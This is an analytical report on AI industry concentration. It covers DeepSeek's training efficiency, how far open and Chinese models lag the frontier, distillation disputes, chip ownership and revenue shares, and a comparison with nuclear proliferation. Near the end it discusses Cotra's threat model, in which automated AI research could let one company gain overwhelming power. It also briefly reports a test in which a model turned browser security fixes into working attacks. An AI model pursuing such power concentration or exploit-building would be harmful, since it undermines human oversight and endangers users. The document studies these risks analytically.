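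V3's low chip-hour count is plausible, though some people doubted it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. That takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per token for each parameter in use. Each chip would then have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its peak at ordinary precision and close to the rate Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas for training costs.

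Comparing V3's cost with the $100 million estimate for GPT-4 exaggerates the saving, because the GPT-4 estimate assumes a higher price per chip-hour, $5.60. At that price, V3 would have cost nearly $16 million. V3 used between a sixth and a seventh as many chip-hours as GPT-4, although its estimated cost was about an eighteenth of GPT-4's.

The largest saving probably came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model made of many blocks that uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so processing a token takes about an eighteenth of the work that a conventional model of the same size would need. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory. It also had the chips exchange data while they calculated, instead of stopping to wait. This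 was especially useful on H800s, because Nvidia had slowed the links between those chips but not their arithmetic.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million hours on H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that V3 was at least as good with an eleventh of the chip-hours. However, Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the gap reflects Meta's compute-heavy design as well as DeepSeek's efficient one. OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The same paper puts Apertus, a Swiss public model, at about 6 million hours on newer chips, more than twice V3's total, though Apertus was far from the frontier. By 2025, then, other skilled developers could also train models efficiently, but a developer without DeepSeek's skill could use more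 chip-hours and still produce a weaker model.

### From R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek's second model, R1, was a reasoning model built on V3. It came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek published the weights and described its methods, so other companies could use both.

V4 followed in the first half of 2026. Its larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule as before, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models. Qu reports in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while Anthropic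 charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Qu also reports that DeepSeek was seeking outside investment for the first time, of at least $300 million.

In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which uses only 16 billion parameters at a time when it writes and 8 billion when it reads (DeepSeek, 2026). The company said the model beat V4-Pro, which uses at least three times as many, and began sending V4-Pro's customers to the smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests gave more support to the claim of good value than to a clear lead in capability. A larger V4.1-Pro was in limited testing in early November, according to the trade report *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (凤凰网, 2026). On 1 December DeepSeek said Huawei chips were serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users (IT之家, *国产算力换挡提速*). Using Huawei chips for inference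 could free some of the company's Nvidia chips for training.

By then DeepSeek was one of several Chinese companies close behind the leaders. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index a day later. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, and the phone maker Xiaomi also entered the field.

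*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the newer models matter more than R1 did because nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming that earns Anthropic its money. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the argument suggests that benchmark scores made the followers of early 2025 look closer to the leaders than they were in practice.

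### Who gains when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how falling costs affect competition. In the model, the price of chips determines how much compute a developer's money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance that compute produces. Both improve over time, so the same performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

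Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. A small developer benefits from the access effect when it matches last year's best model, while the richest developer uses the same improvements to train something better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while the largest investors keep discovering new ones first.

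DeepSeek's models illustrate both effects. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier. Epoch estimates that R1 used about an eighth of the training compute. Six months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 with only 5 per cent more training compute than R1. These scores have wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

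The performance effect weakens if useful performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer could no longer gain much by spending more, and others caught up. Nobody has found such a ceiling for general-purpose models, though particular uses, such as sorting customer emails, may have one.

In the basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's budget stays constant, that efficiency improvements reach every developer equally, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and each one affects how far behind a follower will be.

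### How long a follower takes

A short calculation shows what happens when budgets grow. Suppose that the leader always trains with *R* times as much compute as the follower, that both budgets grow by a factor of *g* each year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. Compute multiplied by efficiency gives effective compute, which determines capability in this model. It grows by a factor of *ga* a year for both developers. The follower has reached the point where the leader was *T* years ago if the leader's effective compute has since grown by a factor of *R*:

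(*ga*)^*T* = *R*, so *T* = ln *R* / ln(*ga*)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and if both compute and efficiency triple each year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 9, or about 1.05 years. The same formula works for budgets in dollars if *a* also includes the falling price of compute.

The lag depends on the ratio between the two budgets, not their size. If a frontier run becomes a hundred times more expensive, a follower that still spends a tenth of the leader's budget stays just as close. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lag, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute because each month of lag represents more progress.

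A follower whose budget does not grow will fall further behind. Its effective compute grows only by a factor of *a* each year, so its lag increases by ln *g* / ln(*ga*) years a year. With *g* and *a* both equal to 3, that is half a year. This is close to what happened to DeepSeek between R1 and V3.2, when it hardly increased its training compute. Its score rose at about 8 points a year, while the frontier rose at 14, according to Epoch AI. At those rates its lag would have grown by nearly five months a year.

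DeepSeek roughly tripled its pre-training compute in the approximately year and a half between V3 and V4, which is about a doubling each year. If the leaders triple their compute annually, a follower that doubles its own falls about two months further behind each year.

The result also depends on *a*, which is difficult to measure. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that it was about 4. In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher argued that it might be as high as 60 for developers who are catching up. The table gives the lag in months for different values of *a*, with *g* fixed at 3.

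| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 15 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 30 times | 23 | 19 | 12 | 8 |

Scher's figure is so much higher partly because it measures catch-up efficiency rather than efficiency at the frontier. A follower that learns from a stronger model's outputs, or from methods that someone else has already tested, needs less compute than the leader did, but the leader cannot use the same shortcut to move ahead. Catch-up efficiency can therefore be much higher, and when it is, a formula with the same *a* for everyone overstates the lag.

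The formula can also understate the lag, because it assumes that improvements reach everyone at once. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change jobs. If each of the leader's improvements takes six months to reach the follower, the lag in the example grows by another three months. DeepSeek, by contrast, is open about its methods, so American companies can copy them and apply them to much larger fleets of chips.

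Small developers may also gain less from the same improvement, so a method that saves a frontier developer nine-tenths of its compute may save a university group far less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared small training runs with and without various innovations and found that the innovations accounted for only a small part of the gains researchers had previously estimated. Much of the rest came from the move to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute.

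### How far behind followers have been

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. The gap widened slightly, to an average of four months, in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. The lag can be longer in particular skills and for Chinese models as a group, even though most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

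| Source | Followers and what the test covers | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, general capability | Late 2025 | 4–8 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, reasoning | First half of 2026 | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 |
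| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general capability | Average since 2023 | 7 |

The Chinese average conceals a range from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

A lag of four months understates the distance. Epoch measured the average gap over the same months at 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The two results can differ because the lag counts back to the first closed model with the same score, while the point gap compares the follower with the best closed model available. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

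Public scores probably also make followers look closer than they are, since the gap between open and closed models grew when Artificial Analysis moved to harder and more private tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities they lack. These lags also measure the time between public releases. If a leader uses a model internally for months before releasing it, the follower is further behind than outsiders can see.

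Even so, followers have stayed closer than the simple formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. With *g* and *a* both at 3, that ratio implies a lag of 15 months. But OpenAI's o3 had passed V3.2's score only seven and a half months before V3.2 came out. For the formula to give that lag, *a* would have to be about 27, far above most estimates of efficiency at the frontier but fairly close to Scher's estimate for catching up. DeepSeek's unusual skill, tests that overstate its models' ability, and learning from other companies' models may each explain some of the difference.

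### Copying instead of training

The quickest way to close the gap is to use a model that someone else has trained. An open-weight release gives others the same capability at once, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Most companies and governments are therefore as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model is, regardless of what they could train themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

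In October 2026 Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but that lag did not protect people whose browsers had not yet received the update.

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, even if its weights are secret. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of an R1 model, and built V4 by training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

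In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot verify these claims, and both companies had a commercial interest in making them.

Judging by Anthropic's own numbers, distillation seems to be only part of the explanation, at least for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. MiniMax had the most by far but has never been the strongest of the three. Even if every exchange contained 5,000 tokens, all 16 million would amount to 80 billion tokens, or about a quarter of one per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A little well-chosen material can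 still help a lot in post-training, and Anthropic may not have detected every account. But distillation cannot replace pre-training or, by itself, take a follower past the frontier.

A follower could steal even an unreleased model, and Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and states to try. A successful theft would cut the follower's lag to almost nothing, regardless of the difference in budgets, but only until the leader trained a better model.

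None of these routes has a close nuclear counterpart, because every bomb needs its own fissile material. A state that stole a finished bomb would have gained only the one bomb its owner lost. Copying a model leaves the original intact, and the recipient can make as many more copies as it likes.

Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on about 18 H100 chips, plus a few more for working memory. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $50 an hour. A small group with a single purpose might not need more than that.

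### The gas centrifuge

The nearest nuclear parallel to cheaper training is the gas centrifuge, which made it easier to produce enriched uranium after 1964. The Manhattan Project had studied centrifuges but dropped them in favour of other methods, mainly gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. After the war, German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet Union had detained developed a simpler machine. One of them, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt it at the University of Virginia. Later centrifuge plants used about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion plants for the same work and could be small enough to hide.

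In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret. Ten years later those two countries and Britain agreed to enrich uranium together for civilian reactors. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch firm that worked on the project, took designs and supplier lists to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan became able to make a bomb in the 1980s and tested one in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

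As with AI, a cheaper method made entry easier for countries that could not have afforded the original, and skilled people spread it. But copying a design is much slower than copying a model, since Pakistan needed years to build the machines and get them working.

The centrifuge had a strong access effect but little performance effect. The United States and the Soviet Union already had far more fissile material than they needed to destroy each other, so cheaper enrichment did not give them a much stronger weapon. They had reached what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Pakistan did not have to match them, because a few dozen simple bombs were enough to deter India. In AI, by contrast, cheaper training helps followers build a working model but also helps the leaders build a better one.

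### Broken barriers or an existing trend

The case that DeepSeek broke the barriers is that it came within months of the leading companies' public models with a fraction of their chips and without being able to buy the best ones freely. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from DeepSeek's V3 that export controls cannot entirely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. Other companies then used DeepSeek's weights and methods, which lowered their cost of entry too.

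Amodei argued the opposite in January 2025. He saw V3 as an expected point on a curve of falling costs, close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. He had an interest in saying so, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter export controls. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* calculates that a model of V3's size should have cost about as much as DeepSeek reported. This supports Amodei's view, but less strongly than it may seem, because the calculation does not show that a model so cheap should have been so good.

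GPT-4 is a better comparison. It took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out 21 months before V3. If efficiency triples each year, a developer in December 2024 should have been able to match GPT-4 with about a seventh of the compute. V3 used about a sixth, but it performed about as well as GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than GPT-4. DeepSeek was therefore somewhat ahead of the trend, but by far less than comparing $5.6 million with $100 million suggests. People were surprised mainly that a Chinese company had reached this level of efficiency and then published the result.

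The years since also fit the trend better. The general lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four, and no Chinese model had set an overall record on Epoch's index by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek had to triple its pre-training compute and look for outside investors to stay within half a year of the leaders. If it had broken the barriers, followers' lags should have shrunk towards zero as others adopted its methods.

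## Whether concentration is rising or falling

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed only months behind the best models. They could keep doing so even if the field became more concentrated in other ways, because a company can have a good model while owning few chips and earning little money. Chip ownership has become more concentrated since 2023. Many more companies can now match an older frontier model, but the number at the current frontier has hardly changed.

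### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. An earlier version of these estimates showed the share rising from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. The level is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but both versions show a rise. The series ends in 2025 because Epoch did not yet have final data for early 2026.

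Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than each of the largest American hyperscalers, and their share had fallen. Ownership has thus become more concentrated by country as well as by company.

Companies outside the top five still have access to many chips, though. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held 29 per cent of these, or 5.8 million, nearly as many as the whole world had owned at the end of 2024. Developers that own few chips can also rent them from any of the five hyperscalers except Meta.

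The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that they accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that other customers led the growth. Earlier in 2025, the cloud companies alone, without Meta, had made up about half. This evidence is partial, because Google and Amazon also design their own chips and could gain share overall while buying less of Nvidia's output. However, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026 instead of renting them, which would move those chips out of the hyperscalers' total.

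### Who uses them

Five companies own most of the chips, but the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives several reasons. Google rents out about half of its AI compute through its cloud business. Google and Meta also run large AI systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies running open-weight models, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

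Whether the five developers used less than half of all running AI compute at the end of 2025 depends on how long new chips take to start working. Epoch's later estimate puts the five's combined fleet at 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running in total, and the five used 38 per cent of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the five used 51 per cent.

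OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips is growing. Its fleet rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled. Its share of all the chips sold by each date rose from about 6 to 9 per cent. There is too little data on the other four developers to show a trend, though Epoch thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster.

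Recent spending figures suggest that the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, have become more equal while widening their lead over most other developers. Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and plans to spend about three times as much in 2026. Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and was due to spend $6 billion in the second, according to press reports that Epoch cites. Its third-quarter spending was nearly $10 billion, including other infrastructure.

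Over the longer run, Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of new chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year. These rates are not directly comparable, because rental prices for chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. At the higher prices, tripling spending buys only 2.3 times the compute and quadrupling it buys about three times, so Anthropic would still be gaining share but OpenAI might not be. However, newer chips give more computing power for the money, and long contracts protect a developer from price rises. Epoch expected both companies' compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, based on outside forecasts of their electricity capacity.

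To show how quickly two companies could come to dominate, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5 times a year, their share reaches 80 per cent in about three years. Small differences in growth rates change the result greatly, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, made the milder prediction that the two or three largest developers would each use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027.

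### Who earns the money

Revenue is even less evenly divided than compute. In September 2026, annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of Epoch's October report on Chinese AI companies. Among the Chinese companies, ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. Together these six had about a tenth as much revenue as the two American companies. The effective number of members among all eight companies is only 2.3.

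The ratio understates Chinese AI revenue somewhat, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, not their whole AI business. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group also arrived at about 10 per cent in September. This agreement adds little confidence, because the two studies give the same figures for nearly every company. They differ on DeepSeek, whose revenue Rhodium put at $500 million.

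Neither study gives an equivalent ratio for an earlier year, so it is unclear whether the Chinese companies are gaining ground. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), and MiniMax's roughly quadrupled. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $65 billion, about a sevenfold increase. Z.ai grew faster in percentage terms, but Anthropic added more revenue, $56 billion compared with $1.5 billion.

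Usage has moved the other way, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch easily between hundreds of models. Chinese models processed roughly 10 per cent of its tokens in early January 2026 and 36 per cent in late April, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI*. By September their share was 46 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for American models. Anthropic handled 15 per cent of the tokens but took more than half of the spending, so customers paid at least five times as much per token for its models as for the rest. OpenRouter and similar marketplaces handle less than a tenth of the world's tokens by one estimate, and they attract customers who shop around, so the shift may not extend to companies with long contracts.

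### Fixed and relative thresholds

The number of models that count as frontier is growing very fast if the threshold is fixed, but rather slowly if it moves. Epoch AI made projections with both kinds of threshold in May 2025.

The fixed threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, and the first model known to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch projected that about 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and 235 by 2030. The relative threshold was a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Since 2010, a median of three models a year have exceeded it, and Epoch projected 11 in 2030, with scenarios ranging from three to 56.

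The projections differ because the largest training run keeps growing, by a factor of 4.6 a year in Epoch's main scenario. If a regulator set a fixed threshold equal to this year's largest run, the threshold would be about a fifth of the largest run after one year, a twentieth after two, and a hundredth after three. Developers train a few very large models and many smaller ones, so the number of models above the threshold would rise each year even if every other developer stayed as far behind the leader as before.

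A relative threshold rises with the largest run, so it measures how many models are near the frontier. Staying above it is expensive. In Epoch's main scenario, the largest run of 2030 uses a $200 billion cluster, so a run a tenth of that size would need roughly $20 billion of hardware. The number of near-frontier models grows, but the total number of notable models grows faster, so near-frontier models become a smaller fraction of the field.

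Epoch calls the historical trend in the relative count weak and considers a constant three models a year plausible. The count also covers models, not companies, and one company may release several.

The contrast is similar when measured by capability. By August 2026, 14 developers had beaten GPT-4's original score, but only six were within seven points of the leader.

The fixed count is more useful for assessing a particular danger, such as a model that can help write cyberattacks, because the danger does not shrink when someone else trains a better model. The relative count is more useful for judging who could dominate the field.

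### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI set 13 of the 18 overall records on Epoch's index between March 2023 and June 2026, and Anthropic and Google set the rest. GPT-4 set the first record and Claude Fable 5 set the last, so the lead passed between companies at least twice and at most nine times in just over three years. OpenAI often beat its own record.

Since then the lead has changed hands often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Google and then Anthropic took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index within two weeks of each other that autumn. The leader also varies by subject. In September, Epoch found that Astra had the highest score ever in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

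The overall lead on Epoch's index has changed hands often since GPT-4 came out, but only among three companies, which is a sign of strong competition among those three. In the nuclear club, by contrast, the United States had the largest stockpile in every year from 1945 to 1964.

### Companies that joined and companies that left

Two of the six companies within seven points of the leader in August 2026, Moonshot and xAI (now SpaceXAI), were founded in 2023, as were DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI trained the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years after its founding. The quickest nuclear programme took three and a half years, and the slowest of the first five took almost ten. State-backed projects outside the United States and China have added to the number of developers only if looser standards are used to count them.

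Other companies have stopped trying to build leading general models after larger companies hired the staff they wanted without buying the whole business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an American start-up that had been training its own large models. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI that summer.

Rising costs had also led several of China's "AI Tigers", a group of prominent start-ups, to stop trying to build general models by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot carried on despite huge losses. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million.

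After SpaceX bought xAI, the combined company, SpaceXAI, agreed in 2026 to rent a rival, Anthropic, the entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had used at the end of 2025, which SpaceXAI could have used for its own models. SpaceXAI is still developing those models. It released Grok 4.6 in August and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

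The nuclear club gained four members in nineteen years, or one every four years and nine months, and lost none. States joined by reaching a fixed standard, so the fairest comparison is with the number of AI developers that have reached a fixed capability threshold. In under three and a half years, 13 more developers reached it, about one every three months. Much of the difference comes from the falling cost of matching an old model. The number of companies that have led the field has grown far more slowly, from one to three.

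| Measure | Period | Change | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute owned by five hyperscalers | Early 2024 to end of 2025 | 63% to 71% | Rising |
| Share of AI compute owned by Chinese companies | To end of 2025 | Down to just over 5% | Rising, between countries |
| Compute used by OpenAI, as a share of all chips sold | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | About 6% to 9% | Rising |
| Revenue of six Chinese companies, relative to OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | About 10% | High, trend unknown |
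| Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | January to September 2026 | About 10% to 46% | Falling, in a small market |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | February 2025 to start of 2027 | 1 to about 30 (projected) | Falling |
| Developers above GPT-4's original score | March 2023 to August 2026 | 1 to 14 | Falling |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run | Since 2010, projected to 2030 | Median of 3 a year, to 11 | Falling slowly, if at all |
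| Companies that have held the capability lead | March 2023 to November 2026 | 1 to 3 | Lower than in 2023, but no newcomer outside the three |

### The advantage of size

The main reason to expect more concentration is that training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A company with more customers can spread that cost across more people and put the revenue into a larger training run, which may then attract more customers. A smaller rival has to find outside money to keep up.

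Chinese companies have so far raised a good deal of capital. Rhodium estimates that they will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, against roughly $800 billion for data centres in the United States. That is about 17 per cent of the American figure, so the gap in investment is smaller than the gap in revenue. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI that year, and they may be willing to wait longer for returns than private investors.

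Even so, 179 billion yuan is only about $27 billion, which would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for about eight months at its third-quarter rate. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, so DeepSeek's funding depends much more on hopes of future growth. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, says Chinese developers will rely heavily on a favourable stock market, which China has not reliably had. The large companies also have less cash to spare, as the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

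Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* predicts that the leaders' revenue growth will slow as they approach the size of the world's largest companies. Chip production would also limit them. Once OpenAI and Anthropic used most of the world's AI compute, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, so their share would stop rising, though at a very high level. Epoch estimates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the world to more than double its AI investment annually, starting from about $1 trillion.

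### When models become interchangeable

Commoditisation happens when competing products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. If AI models became commodities, a leading developer could no longer charge much more than its competitors and would lose part of the revenue that pays for its next model.

There are signs that concentration is falling just below the frontier. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described start-ups and large American companies quietly using Chinese models to control their AI bills. A month later it cited figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for platforms offering open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated business spending on AI.

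Z.ai's experience shows how commoditisation can take business away from a developer. On 26 August 2026 it put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. Other companies began offering the model within hours, and by 15 September 26 did, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. In those 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent, while total use of the model grew by 17 per cent. DeepSeek has the same problem. Epoch estimates that it receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

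Cheap open models therefore spread the use of AI among many suppliers but make it harder for their developers to pay for new models. If enough of those developers gave up, the leaders would face fewer competitors near the frontier. Moonshot is trying to avoid this funding problem with its licence for Kimi K3, which requires hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate commercial agreement. Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud services earn from K3. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a licence, because the law has not settled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

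Customers pay high prices for Anthropic's frontier models, which suggests that they do not consider cheaper models equivalent. That could change if cheaper models became good enough for most work.

### Automated research and the value of a short lead

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes how a small lead could become decisive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, each month would bring much more progress, so a three-month lead would mean a far larger gap in capability than it does today. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

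At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points. If research went ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to 35 points, well over the 20 that separated Mistral from the leader in August 2026. A developer three months behind would go through the same acceleration three months later, but by then the leader might have used its advantage to secure its position.

The argument depends on how fast automated research would be. Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on chips, and experiments already take up much of the leading developers' compute. If that limited progress to two or three times today's rate, a three-month lead would equal 7 to 10 points, a large gap but within the range that followers have closed before. The gap would shrink if progress later slowed or the leader's methods leaked.

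Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, had recently been doubling about every month. That figure measures how much work the researchers give to AI, not how much faster their research goes. Public models show no sign yet of a runaway leader. OpenAI's two-point lead in September was equal to less than two months of progress at the recent rate, and in November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index. But public scores could miss the early stages of what Cotra describes, because a company might keep its best model for its own researchers.

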